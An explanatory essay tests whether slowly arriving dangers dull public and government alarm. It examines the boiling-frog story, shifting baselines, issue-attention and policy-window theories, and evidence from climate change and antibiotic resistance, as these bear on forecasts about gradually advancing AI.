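# Does the gradual arrival of risky technologies blunt public and institutional alarm?

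## The claim and how to test it

Many people believe that societies react to sudden dangers but get used to slow ones. In the usual illustration, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in slowly heated water never notices the change and is cooked. Writers have applied this story to the Cold War, climate change, civil liberties and abusive relationships. The corresponding forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) is that if systems grow more capable a little at a time, no single step will alarm people enough to make governments act, even though the same total change would have caused an outcry had it come all at once.

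Experiments on real frogs only partly bear the story out. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water at nearly 4 °C a minute. An 1873 account, reprinted by Grist in *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs*, describes an intact frog that noticed the heat and grew uneasy at 25 °C, struggled to get out but had no exit, and died at 42 °C. A frog without a brain sat in the water throughout.

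Heinzmann (1872), a medical student in Jena, then tried much slower heating in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven*. He put an intact frog on moss in a basin, free to jump away, and hid it behind a cardboard screen. The frog sat still for 95 minutes while the water warmed from 23 to 39 °C, by which time its body was rigid from the heat. Several repeats had the same result. But a great many attempts failed, often because a slammed door or a falling object startled the frog, and every attempt failed when the water warmed faster than about 0.3 °C a minute.

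In the best modern test, *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) warmed young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid. All 15 well-hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the speed of heating (0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute) made no detectable difference to when frogs got out. Of 15 frogs that had lost a fifth of their weight in water, eight stayed and died. The slowest heating rate was about the same as Heinzmann's, but the species was different and the container held air instead of water, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

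A frog can evidently die in the pot because it fails to notice the heat, because it can't get out, or because it is in no state to move. The story is only about failing to notice, and people who apply it to governments tend to overlook the other two possibilities, which are at least as likely.

There is some evidence that gradual change blunts reactions in people too. Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, ran an experiment in which participants received a subsidy for paying into a common good. Contributions responded strongly when the subsidy rose quickly to a high level, but only modestly when it rose gradually to the same level. When the subsidy rose to an intermediate level, the response was modest at either speed. The experiment tested subsidies rather than dangers, and a laboratory game differs greatly from a parliament, so the result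 does little more than make the claim plausible.

### Four steps

The argument about AI is a chain, and each link can break separately.

1. Slow change moves people's idea of normal. They judge the present against recent experience and not against some point in the past. This is wrong if people keep comparing today with the same old reference point while the danger grows.
2. A moved idea of normal lowers concern. This is wrong if worry holds steady or rises while people's sense of the ordinary shifts. It could easily happen: someone may find hot summers unremarkable and still worry about them, having learned of the danger from scientists and not from the weather.
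3. Lower concern means less action. Two patterns would count against this: governments that act firmly on a risk few people worry about, and governments that do little about a risk most people worry about.
4. AI progress is gradual in the relevant sense. This is wrong if new abilities, or their visible effects, arrive in jumps, or if they speed up faster than people can adjust.

Steps 1 and 2 together are usually called normalization. People come to treat as ordinary a condition they once saw as unusual or unacceptable, though it is no less harmful. In a related process, the normalization of deviance, people in an organization gradually accept departures from its own safety rules because no disaster has followed.

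If any link fails, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true for another reason. For instance, governments might ignore AI because regulating it is expensive, rather than because people's baselines have shifted.

### What a moving baseline hides

Step 1 relies on a shifting baseline, a reference point for "normal" that moves with recent experience. A fixed baseline, such as the global temperature before industrialization, stays the same.

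Suppose a quantity rises at a steady rate r, so that after t years it stands r × t above where it began. Suppose also that people compare it with an average of past values, and that those values are on average L years old. On a straight line, that average is simply the value L years ago, or r × (t − L). The gap people notice is therefore

r × t − r × (t − L) = r × L

The time t has dropped out. However long the rise goes on, the gap stays the same size.

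If the climate warms by 0.2 °C a decade, or 0.02 °C a year, and people compare each year with a baseline five years old (researchers have found a lag of about a few years for unusual weather), the gap they could notice is always 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 °C. Someone with a fixed baseline would see a gap of 1 °C after 50 years. Local temperatures vary by far more than 0.1 °C from one year to the next, so people with a moving baseline may notice no warming at all.

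If the warming rate then doubles to 0.4 °C a decade, the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.2 °C over the next five years and stays there until the rate changes again. If the rate keeps rising, the gap keeps widening. A moving baseline therefore hides the total warming but not its acceleration. Anything that lengthens memory, such as written records or older people's testimony, increases the lag L and so widens the gap, even if the danger hasn't changed.

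This is a problem for the forecast about AI. If an ability doubles every year and the lag is again five years, the remembered value is one thirty-second of today's. The gap is then about 97% of today's value, so a moving baseline would hide almost nothing. The forecast holds only if people notice ratios rather than amounts. To someone who thinks in ratios, an AI system that doubles in ability every year is always 32 times better than the one they remember, and a constant 32 may come to feel as ordinary as a constant 0.1 °C. Which scale people use for AI is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because "ability" has no agreed unit. So "gradual in the relevant sense" can't just mean that no single release was a shock.

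The formula also doesn't address step 2. It gives the size of the gap people notice but doesn't show whether that gap is what worries them.

### Concern, salience and action

"Alarm" can mean at least three things. Concern is the share of people who say a risk worries them. Salience is how high they rank it against other issues, for example whether they name it among their top two. Institutional action is what governments, international bodies and companies do about it, through laws, treaties, agencies, budgets and binding rules. A large majority can worry about something that hardly anyone votes on. As Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a paper on slow-moving crises, citizens may worry about an emerging threat while politicians dismiss it, and a symbolic gesture may calm some citizens and stir up others. Political scientists have several accounts of how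 the three are connected, and none of them treats speed of arrival as the main factor.

The best known is the "issue-attention cycle" of the economist Anthony Downs. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes five stages. First, a bad condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Second, dramatic events or something else alarm the public, which is also very confident that the problem can be solved. Third, people realize what a solution would cost, and that millions of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Fourth, interest falls as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, usually just as a newer issue comes along. Fifth, the problem gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

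Downs thought that problems of this kind share some traits: only a minority suffers from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and the problems do not stay exciting for long. Gradual arrival is not one of these traits. In his account, cost and boredom end alarm, and they would end it after a sudden shock too. A fall in concern about a slow risk is therefore not enough to support the claim, which its supporters usually don't acknowledge. Concern about slow risks has to fall further or faster than concern about sudden ones, or never rise as high.

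Downs relied on impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for his cycle in data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* covers 2,071 changes in the organization of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982 (agencies created, replaced or abolished), sorted by policy area and decade. The changes came in waves. In environmental policy, for example, the paper records none before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 in the next. The peaks came during or just after the peak of public concern, which supports step 3.

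What happened afterwards supports it less. In five areas that had peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, among them defense, welfare and education, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, and agencies outlived the alarm that created them. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, was an exception, with about the same level of activity before and after by Peters and Hogwood's figures. They also acknowledge that an agency can change its name without changing its policy. Still, if a burst of alarm leaves institutions behind, a good deal of action can continue after concern falls, and the timing of the burst matters more than how long it lasts.

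### Windows, events and creeping crises

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered a different picture, in which problems, policy proposals and politics run in separate streams. Big changes happen when the three meet, so that a recognized problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. This meeting point is called a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity in a recent book on Kingdon's approach. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention shifts to something else before officials can work out options from scratch. Solutions may therefore have to exist before a problem gets attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that windows also close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

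On this view, a slow danger has one advantage that the frog story leaves out. It gives people time to write a law, negotiate a draft treaty or develop a substitute chemical before the policy window opens, though they may not use that time.

Windows are often opened by focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. The idea is Kingdon's, but the political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that Kingdon's version was too broad (Birkland 2018) and gave it a tighter definition, which Mowl (2005) summarizes in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*. Under this definition, the event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably call it harmful or see it as a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, so officials can't manage the news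 before the public hears it. Even under the tighter definition, some events produce no change, as Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) note in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, and focusing events work differently in different policy areas.

The clause about worse harm to come covers what people in AI policy call a warning shot, an event that shows a larger future danger without being a catastrophe itself.

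Boin and colleagues give an example from the Netherlands. Experts had warned for years that Dutch gangs were major players in the drug trade and that their violence was getting worse, but politicians had not made it a priority. On 18 September 2019, Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, was shot dead outside his Amsterdam home. The next day politicians said they were shocked and called for a broad effort against organized crime. So a slow problem can produce sudden events, and a claim about slow dangers has to account for them.

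Boin and colleagues call such problems creeping crises, and their definition has five parts:

- The threat is to widely shared values or to systems that sustain life. A nuisance does not qualify.
- It develops across both time and space. War in Syria, for instance, became a border emergency in Europe in 2015.
- Smaller events foreshadow it, often ones that look isolated and manageable.
- Attention to it varies, between groups and over time.
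- The authorities deal with it inadequately.

The idea is useful because it includes something the frog story lacks, which is that treating a symptom early can make attention drift away, so that a partial success lets the threat regain strength. But the last part of the definition requires failure, so a slow threat that governments handled well isn't a creeping crisis. No list of creeping crises, however long, can therefore show that slow threats get a weak response. "Creeping" is also a loose word for some of the examples, such as COVID-19, which went from first reports to a pandemic in a few months.

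### Three speeds

COVID-19 spread quickly, but it looks like a creeping crisis because governments were slow to react. It is easy to confuse how fast a harm builds, how fast people discover it, and how fast the technology that causes it spreads.

The rate at which a harm grows can be very different from the rate at which people see it grow. The damage to the ozone layer built up over years, but the news of the hole came abruptly. In the formula above, r is the rate at which people *see* a quantity change, so a harm that grew for decades and came to light in a week behaves like a sudden one. Step 1 can therefore fail even when the danger itself is gradual.

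A technology's spread affects the response through dependence rather than perception. Boin and colleagues suggest that a society may recognize a creeping crisis and choose to live with it because many people depend on whatever produces the threat, such as cheap antibiotics, cars or big data. If a product spreads quickly and does harm slowly, many people will depend on it before anyone can demonstrate the harm. Gradual harm would then be harder to stop even if no one's baseline had shifted. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If people have lost track of what is normal, better records and fixed reference points should help. If they know the danger but depend on the product too much to give it up, more information will do little, and society has to act before the dependence sets in.

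### Rival explanations and famous cases

Dependence is one case of a broader rival explanation, that the cost of the remedy can affect whether people act. A cheap substitute can make action easy even when alarm is modest, and an expensive one can block action even when alarm is high.

Another rival explanation is the strength of the producers. Downs's example was American car owners and the highway lobby, who benefited from a rule against spending fuel taxes on public transport. A visible culprit probably matters as well, since it is easier to act against one company or one chemical than against a practice that half the population takes part in. Officials who ignored a long-building problem also have reason to keep quiet, because raising it draws attention to their neglect. The last rival explanation is competition between states. A government that restrains its industry suffers losses at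 home and may watch other countries pull ahead, whether the danger arrives quickly or slowly.

Each of these factors could by itself produce a weak response to a gradual danger, and they tend to accompany gradualness. The ideal test would compare a slow risk with a sudden one that matched it in cost, producers, culprit and rivalry, but the historical record has no such pairs. The closest alternative is to find when the response strengthened or stalled in each case and ask which of these factors had changed just before.

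The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Climate change, antibiotic resistance, the ozone hole and nuclear testing are all famous, and a risk usually becomes famous through a spectacular failure, success or event. Choosing famous cases leaves out slow hazards that engineers quietly fixed and sudden accidents that people soon forgot. Peters and Hogwood avoided this problem by counting every organizational change they could find, but their data don't record how quickly each problem arose. One slow risk that met a strong response is enough to refute the claim that slow risks never do, but four famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often it happens.

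## Climate change

The Earth was 1.1 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. *Know Your Stripes?*, a study of a climate graphic, quotes that figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Such a rise over more than a century is too slow for anyone to feel, so if gradual change dulls alarm anywhere, it should do so here. Public opinion on climate change is also probably better measured than opinion on any other slow danger, because pollsters have asked Americans about it since 1989.

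### Does the idea of normal weather move?

The most direct test of step 1 comes from Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected all Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 that carried a location in the continental United States, a total of 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million users. They used a list of words to identify posts about weather and checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 posts. They assumed that people comment on weather when they find it unusual.

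For each county and week of the year, the study defined a temperature anomaly as the departure from the 1981–1990 average. It then regressed the logarithm of the number of weather posts on the current anomaly and the anomalies of the previous 15 years, controlling for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties, seasons and years. In effect, the regression compares places that have warmed or cooled by different amounts since the 1980s.

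In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first. After more than five years in a row of such cold, it drew none. In hot, humid weather, comment on an extra 3 °C faded even faster, though this estimate is rougher. From the rate of fading, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people seemed to be using. For a given place and week in year y it is

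B(y) = w₂ × T(y − 2) + w₃ × T(y − 3) + … + w₈ × T(y − 8)

where T(y − k) is the anomaly k years earlier, and the weight wₖ is that year's share of the total fading effect. Weather from two to eight years back therefore sets the standard, and weather from two to four years back counts most.

They applied this baseline to 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100 under a very high emissions scenario. Warming became very large relative to the fixed 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, as the r × L formula predicts. Relative to the moving baseline, the weather would have seemed cooler than normal in 26% of years.

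People may talk less about unusual weather because they have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners or warmer coats, or because it bothers them as much as ever but no longer surprises them. To distinguish these explanations, Moore and colleagues used two programs to score how positive or negative the language was in posts that did not mention weather. Posts were gloomier in unusually cold weeks when temperatures were already low, and in unusually hot weeks when it was already hot and humid. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered as they talked less about the weather, but their posts were still gloomier after five to ten years of the same anomaly, long after they had stopped remarking on it. The researchers therefore inferred normalization rather than adaptation.

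The study is good evidence for step 1, but Twitter's users were younger than the general public, and they chose what to post. The hot-weather results, which matter most for global warming, are the weakest, because the effect shrank and became very uncertain when the researchers included dry places. The data are also noisy, so finding no sign of adaptation doesn't show that nobody adapted. And people might post less about mild winters either because they have forgotten that winters used to be colder or because they remember but no longer think it worth a post, and a count of posts can't separate the two.

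Moore and colleagues also limit their finding to average temperatures, and think people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires. Their analysis of step 2 was preliminary, using a simple regression and measuring belief in climate change rather than worry about it. Across counties, belief varied with how warm recent weather was relative to the moving baseline, even after they controlled for total warming since the 1980s.

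### What older people remember

Older people tend to have a different idea of a normal environment from younger people, which is evidence against the theory that people reset their idea of normal every few years. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies from 30 countries that compared the environmental baselines of people of different ages. A baseline counts as higher if the person regards a healthier environment as normal or reports a larger change from the past. Of the 77 measures in these studies, on subjects such as rainfall, fish stocks and water quality, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those (86%) older people had the higher baseline. For climate alone, the figure was 24 of 31.

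Soga and Gaston reached these figures by vote counting, in which each measure gets one vote for the direction of its result. A survey of a few dozen people therefore counts as much as a survey of thousands, and a tiny difference between age groups counts as much as a huge one. The method also drops unclear results. When these are included, the share of measures in which older people held the higher baseline falls to 71% overall and 57% for climate. Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries studies that found no age effect were never published. Older people may also misremember the past, although most of the studies come from places where the environment has got worse. Every study questioned people only once, so none can show that anyone's baseline changed.

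The climate studies are even narrower. Of the 42 climate measures, 39 came from people such as farmers and fishers, and only one from a high-income country.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if people draw on different memories for different questions. A person deciding whether to tweet about a warm Tuesday compares it with the last few years, while a farmer asked about rainfall over a lifetime can describe conditions much further back. On this reading, what surprises people depends on a moving baseline, but they keep longer memories and can recall them when asked. This matters for step 2 because people might base their worries on either the baseline or the longer memories.

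### The frozen lake

How gradual a change looks also depends on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over the years, and others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the data so that both showed an equally strong trend. People who saw the lake record judged that climate change had affected the town more, by 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.40). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

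*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account of the work, traces the idea to one of the researchers, who learned as a student at Princeton that the local lake had stopped freezing reliably and that older residents missed the skating. It also reports the surprising result that people who saw the lake record thought the *temperature* had changed more.

A follow-up with 398 people suggested an explanation. Those who saw the lake record were more likely to report a turning point in the data, and they agreed more closely on the year it happened. The underlying change was gradual, but a yes-or-no record of whether the lake froze shows mostly frozen winters followed by mostly ice-free ones, and people see a break between the two.

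This supports the idea that the speed at which people *see* a change matters more than the speed of the change itself. It is weaker evidence about shifting baselines, because a graph shows people the whole history at once, so they don't have to remember it. The experiments measured how large people thought the impact was, not whether they worried more or wanted a different policy. The researchers leave the effect on action to future work.

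### Has worry faded?

If step 2 were right, Americans' concern should have fallen as they got used to a warming climate. The polling firm Gallup has asked them since 1989 how much they personally worry about global warming. The table gives the first reading, the main highs and lows, and the latest figure, from Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

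| Year | A great deal | A fair amount | Only a little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 35% | 28% | 30% |
| 1997 | 24% | 26% | 46% |
| 2000 | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| 2004 | 26% | 25% | 47% |
| 2007 | 41% | 24% | 34% |
| 2011 | 25% | 26% | 48% |
| 2017 | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2020 | 46% | 19% | 34% |
| 2023 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% | 22% | 35% |

Worry has gone up and down, and since 2017 it has stayed near its peak. Gallup changed the wording of the question around 2009 and again in 2015, but neither change coincides with the big jump between 2016 and 2017.

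In the same poll, 63% of Americans worried a great deal about air pollution in 1989, and 35% about global warming. In 2025 the figure was 40% for both. American air got much cleaner over that period while the climate got worse, so people's worry seems to have followed the problems to some extent.

The comparison also helps explain the slump of 2009 to 2011, which looks most like fatigue. Worry about global warming and worry about air pollution each fell by nine points in those two years, and worry about drinking water fell by eight. The country was coming out of a deep recession, which probably pushed environmental problems in general down people's lists of concerns. That is a more likely explanation than Americans suddenly getting used to all three problems.

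Two splits within the public, by party and by age, are even harder to reconcile with step 2. Between 2009–2016 and the years since 2017, the average share worrying a great deal rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents, but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, with a low of 6% in 2026. These groups have lived through much the same slow warming, so habituation should have moved them in the same direction. In 2025, 49% of Americans aged 18 to 34 worried a great deal, against 35% of those aged 55 and over, although the shifting-baseline account predicts that younger people should worry least because they have the shortest memories of the old climate. Young Americans differ from old ones in many other ways, including how they vote, so this doesn't show that a short memory has no effect on worry, but it does suggest that any effect is small next to the effects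 of those other differences.

The case for step 2 is that worry has not kept pace with the danger. Worry rose by nine points in 37 years, while the world warmed by very roughly 0.8 °C. Whether that is a muted response depends on how much worry one thinks the extra warming deserved, which polls can't determine.

### Storms, floods and warm winters

Dramatic weather might raise public worry in a way that slow warming doesn't. Gallup has asked Americans in most years since 2012 whether their local winter was warmer than usual, and Gallup (2021) gives the earlier answers. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, between 63% and 79% reported a warm winter, and each time the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. Cold winters did less to lower worry. In 2014, 66% said the winter had been colder than usual, but worry rose by a point. Three warm winters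 are a small sample, and the third came just after Donald Trump took office, which may itself have raised worry among his opponents.

People who notice a warm winter are also readier now to connect it with climate change. In 2012, about 38% of those who noticed one attributed it mainly to global warming. In 2026, 68% of those who noticed one attributed it to human-caused climate change, although far fewer people noticed a warm winter that year (33%, compared with 79% in 2012).

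Blaming climate change for extreme weather may affect support for climate policy more than experiencing the weather does. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support five widely discussed climate policies, while exposure to most types of extreme weather did not predict support. The causation could run the other way, since people who already support climate policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood. *Studying extreme events*, a review of research across several disciplines, reports similarly mixed results. Some studies link direct experience of extreme weather to greener voting and willingness to pay higher taxes, but such events often seem to reinforce the opinions people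 already hold.

Mohanty, Powdthavee and colleagues (2026), in *How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?*, matched surveys from 93 countries with records of disasters in each respondent's region. Doubling the number of disasters in a year was associated with a fall of less than 0.07 points in life satisfaction, on a scale of about ten points, compared with 0.21 for being separated from a spouse. They found no reliable effect in the United States. They suspect that most voters will therefore not support expensive climate policies until disasters are far more common, but this goes beyond their evidence. The estimates average over whole regions, where most people escaped the flood or drought, and people who are satisfied with their lives can still vote for a carbon tax.

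Americans say they increasingly notice the impact of extreme heat, according to an AP-NORC survey covered in KATC's *New poll reveals how extreme heat is changing Americans' lives* (2026). But what they notice depends partly on politics. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), eight in ten Democrats but only a third of Republicans said they had felt the effects of climate change.

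### Policy since 1988

In 1988, during a summer of drought and heat, the climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun, and the UN set up the IPCC later that year. In 1992 governments signed a framework convention on climate change with no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts only from rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. The European Union opened a carbon market in 2005, and Britain wrote emissions targets into law in 2008. Countries failed to agree on a binding successor to Kyoto at a summit in Copenhagen in 2009. In 2015 nearly every country backed the Paris Agreement. The US Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. In 2025 a new Congress cut short many of the law's tax credits, and in February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding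 that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for regulating them.

Governments have thus done a good deal about a slow danger, but far less than enough. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 22 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

Cost, free-riding and industry opposition would explain much of the shortfall in climate action even if normalization had no effect. A country that suffers 2% of the world's climate damage gets back two cents of every dollar of damage it prevents, so it is tempted to free-ride by letting others pay, however alarmed its citizens are. The US Senate raised this concern before Kyoto, when it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. Oil, coal and car companies lobbied against the Kyoto treaty through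 a group called the Global Climate Coalition. In 2018, the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of mass protests over the cost of living.

Adoption of climate remedies sped up where they became cheap. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, and installation soared even in places like Texas, where concern about climate change is not especially strong.

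The timing of US policy changes is also evidence against normalization. Warming was gradual throughout, so gradualness can't explain why policy retreated in 2001, when President George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto, advanced in 2022 and retreated again in 2025. Each of these turns followed a change of party in the White House. In 2026, the government was dismantling climate policy even though Gallup found public worry near its record high, which contradicts step 3.

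Normalization might still explain why public pressure is so mild, which the other three don't. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 930 registered voters that Yale and George Mason University ran in April 2026, found that 77% supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant and 49% wanted the president and Congress to treat global warming as a high or very high priority. Yet 59% said a candidate's position on fossil fuels would not decide their vote for Congress, and only 2% were taking part in a campaign to get officials to act. A moving baseline would produce this combination of widespread concern and low salience, because a summer much like the last few gives people no new reason to act.

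People might also seem used to climate change for other reasons. They may think few others share their views. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyses a survey in which Americans guessed how many others agreed with them. They underestimated support for building renewable energy on public land, which 80% favoured, by about 36 percentage points, and worry about climate change by about 21. Others may have given up, which can look the same from outside as having got used to the problem. In a Pew Research Center poll reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 62% of Americans said countries would not do enough to avoid the worst impacts, up nine points in four years. Among Democrats, the rise was 18 points.

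One polling series does fit the idea that the public is becoming less alarmed. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 67% of Americans said in 2018 that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The share fell to 56% in 2023, which is easy to explain because President Joe Biden's government was doing more. By March 2026 most of that work had ended or was ending, but the share had recovered only to 60%. People may have lowered their expectations of government, or some may have decided that Biden had gone too far. Pew's figures aren't enough to tell which.

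### The 1.5 °C limit and the Paris cycle

The Paris Agreement has a fixed baseline and a fixed schedule, neither of which depends on whether people notice the warming. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Every five years, each country must submit a new emissions plan, whether or not anyone is alarmed that year, and each plan should go further than the last. Governments also review their collective progress every five years. At the first review, in Dubai in 2023, they called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

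In 2024, the global temperature was about 1.55 °C above the pre-industrial average by the World Meteorological Organization's estimate, making it the first calendar year above the 1.5 °C limit. The year 2025 was slightly cooler. Scientists judge the limit by an average over about 20 years, so a single year above 1.5 °C doesn't breach it. This prevents a false alarm from one hot year, but a 20-year average describes the climate of about ten years ago. Although people chose the limit for its clarity, confirmation that the world has crossed it could therefore come a decade late unless scientists combine past measurements with forecasts.

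A pre-committed threshold is a measurable level, set in advance, at which a stated action must follow. The 1.5 °C limit is not one, so no country had to do anything new when the 2024 average exceeded 1.5 °C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that the long-term average would very likely pass 1.5 °C within the next decade, and officials now talk of "overshoot", in which the world exceeds the limit and later returns below it. Officials may simply be describing the physics honestly, but this is also what normalization would look like with a fixed baseline, where the number stays the same and people change what it means to exceed it.

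Only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans with targets for 2035. By the end of September, 64 had submitted plans, covering about 30% of global emissions, and more followed around the Belém climate summit that November. The agreement lets each country decide what its plan contains and sets no penalty for a late or weak one.

The United States gave notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, on 27 January 2026, as the treaty allows.

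Even so, the outlook has improved since the Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme estimated warming by 2100 at about 2.8 °C under the policies in force in 2025, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the agreement. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement's cycle of plans and stocktakes and how much from cheap solar panels and batteries, which would have spread anyway. The next stocktake is due in 2028, and the next round of plans in 2030.

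## Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance builds up over decades, as climate change does, but far fewer people have worried about it. It shows how governments treat a slow danger that never caused much public alarm.

### How resistance grows and whom it kills

In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or a borrowed gene that lets them survive a drug. Treatment kills their rivals and leaves them room to multiply. Suppose one bacterium in 1,000 is resistant, and a course of antibiotics kills 99% of the sensitive bacteria but only 10% of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to sensitive bacteria then grows 90-fold (0.9 ÷ 0.01) with each course:

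ratio after n courses = starting ratio × 90ⁿ

After one course about 8% of the bacteria are resistant, and after two about 89%. Across a whole country this takes years, because most bacteria aren't exposed to the drug at any given time and because resistance often slows their growth. But the pattern is similar: resistance stays rare for a long time and then rises fast, and nobody can see it spreading without laboratory tests.

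The deaths are also hard to see. When a patient with leukaemia catches a bloodstream infection and the first antibiotic fails, the death certificate may mention only leukaemia or sepsis, so researchers have to estimate the toll. The main estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. Its 2024 paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimates that about 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. About 1.14 million of these, or 24%, were attributable to resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the resistant infections had been equivalent infections that the drugs could treat.

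These results come from models. GRAM's earlier paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), gave estimates for 204 countries and territories, including places with no data. In one modelling step, the 2024 paper used records from 23 countries to estimate how often sepsis was involved in deaths from other causes.

Total deaths from resistance rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019, so even someone who remembered the 1990 total and compared later totals with it would have seen little change. Deaths among children under five more than halved, largely because fewer caught serious infections, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. The trend was clearer for particular bacteria. Deaths attributable to methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a common hospital infection, more than doubled, from 57,200 to 130,000.

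GRAM's central forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance and 8.22 million associated with it. A review for the British government earlier projected 10 million deaths a year by then. That figure was widely quoted, but other researchers criticized it, and it also covered malaria and HIV. GRAM's team estimated that new drugs against one major group of bacteria would avert about 11 million deaths from resistance by 2050, while better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics would avert 92 million deaths from all causes. Many people still die because they get no antibiotic, so governments can't treat the problem simply as one of overuse.

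### Eighty years of warnings

In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that the same had occasionally happened in the body (Fleming, 1945, *Penicillin*). He imagined a Mr. X who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin and infects his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." He was worried about careless individuals and didn't foresee that doctors and farmers using the drug as intended would also select for resistance.

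By 1948 more than half of the staphylococci in one London hospital were resistant to penicillin. But chemists kept producing new antibiotics, so doctors could usually switch drugs. This probably kept alarm low for decades, because patients still recovered and each new drug seemed to solve the problem.

Farmers had begun adding small doses of antibiotics to feed because this made healthy animals grow faster. After outbreaks of resistant gut infections in the 1960s, the British government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. Its 1969 report recommended that farmers stop using drugs important in human medicine as growth promoters. Britain ended the use of penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters in 1971, but vets could still prescribe them, and farms went on using large amounts. The European Union did not ban the last antibiotic growth promoters until January 2006.

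The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first global strategy on antibiotic resistance on 11 September 2001, and it drew little attention. Its member states adopted a fuller action plan in 2015, and the UN General Assembly issued a declaration in 2016. A second UN declaration, in 2024, set a target of 10% fewer deaths associated with resistance by 2030. Based on GRAM's 2019 figure of 4.95 million, that would be about 4.5 million deaths a year.

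Many more countries have national plans for antimicrobial resistance than have funded and fully implemented them. According to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries now report having a plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% report both the necessary funding and full implementation. Governments fill in the survey themselves, so the true share may be lower. In a 2024 survey cited in WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026), 10% of countries reported dedicated domestic funding.

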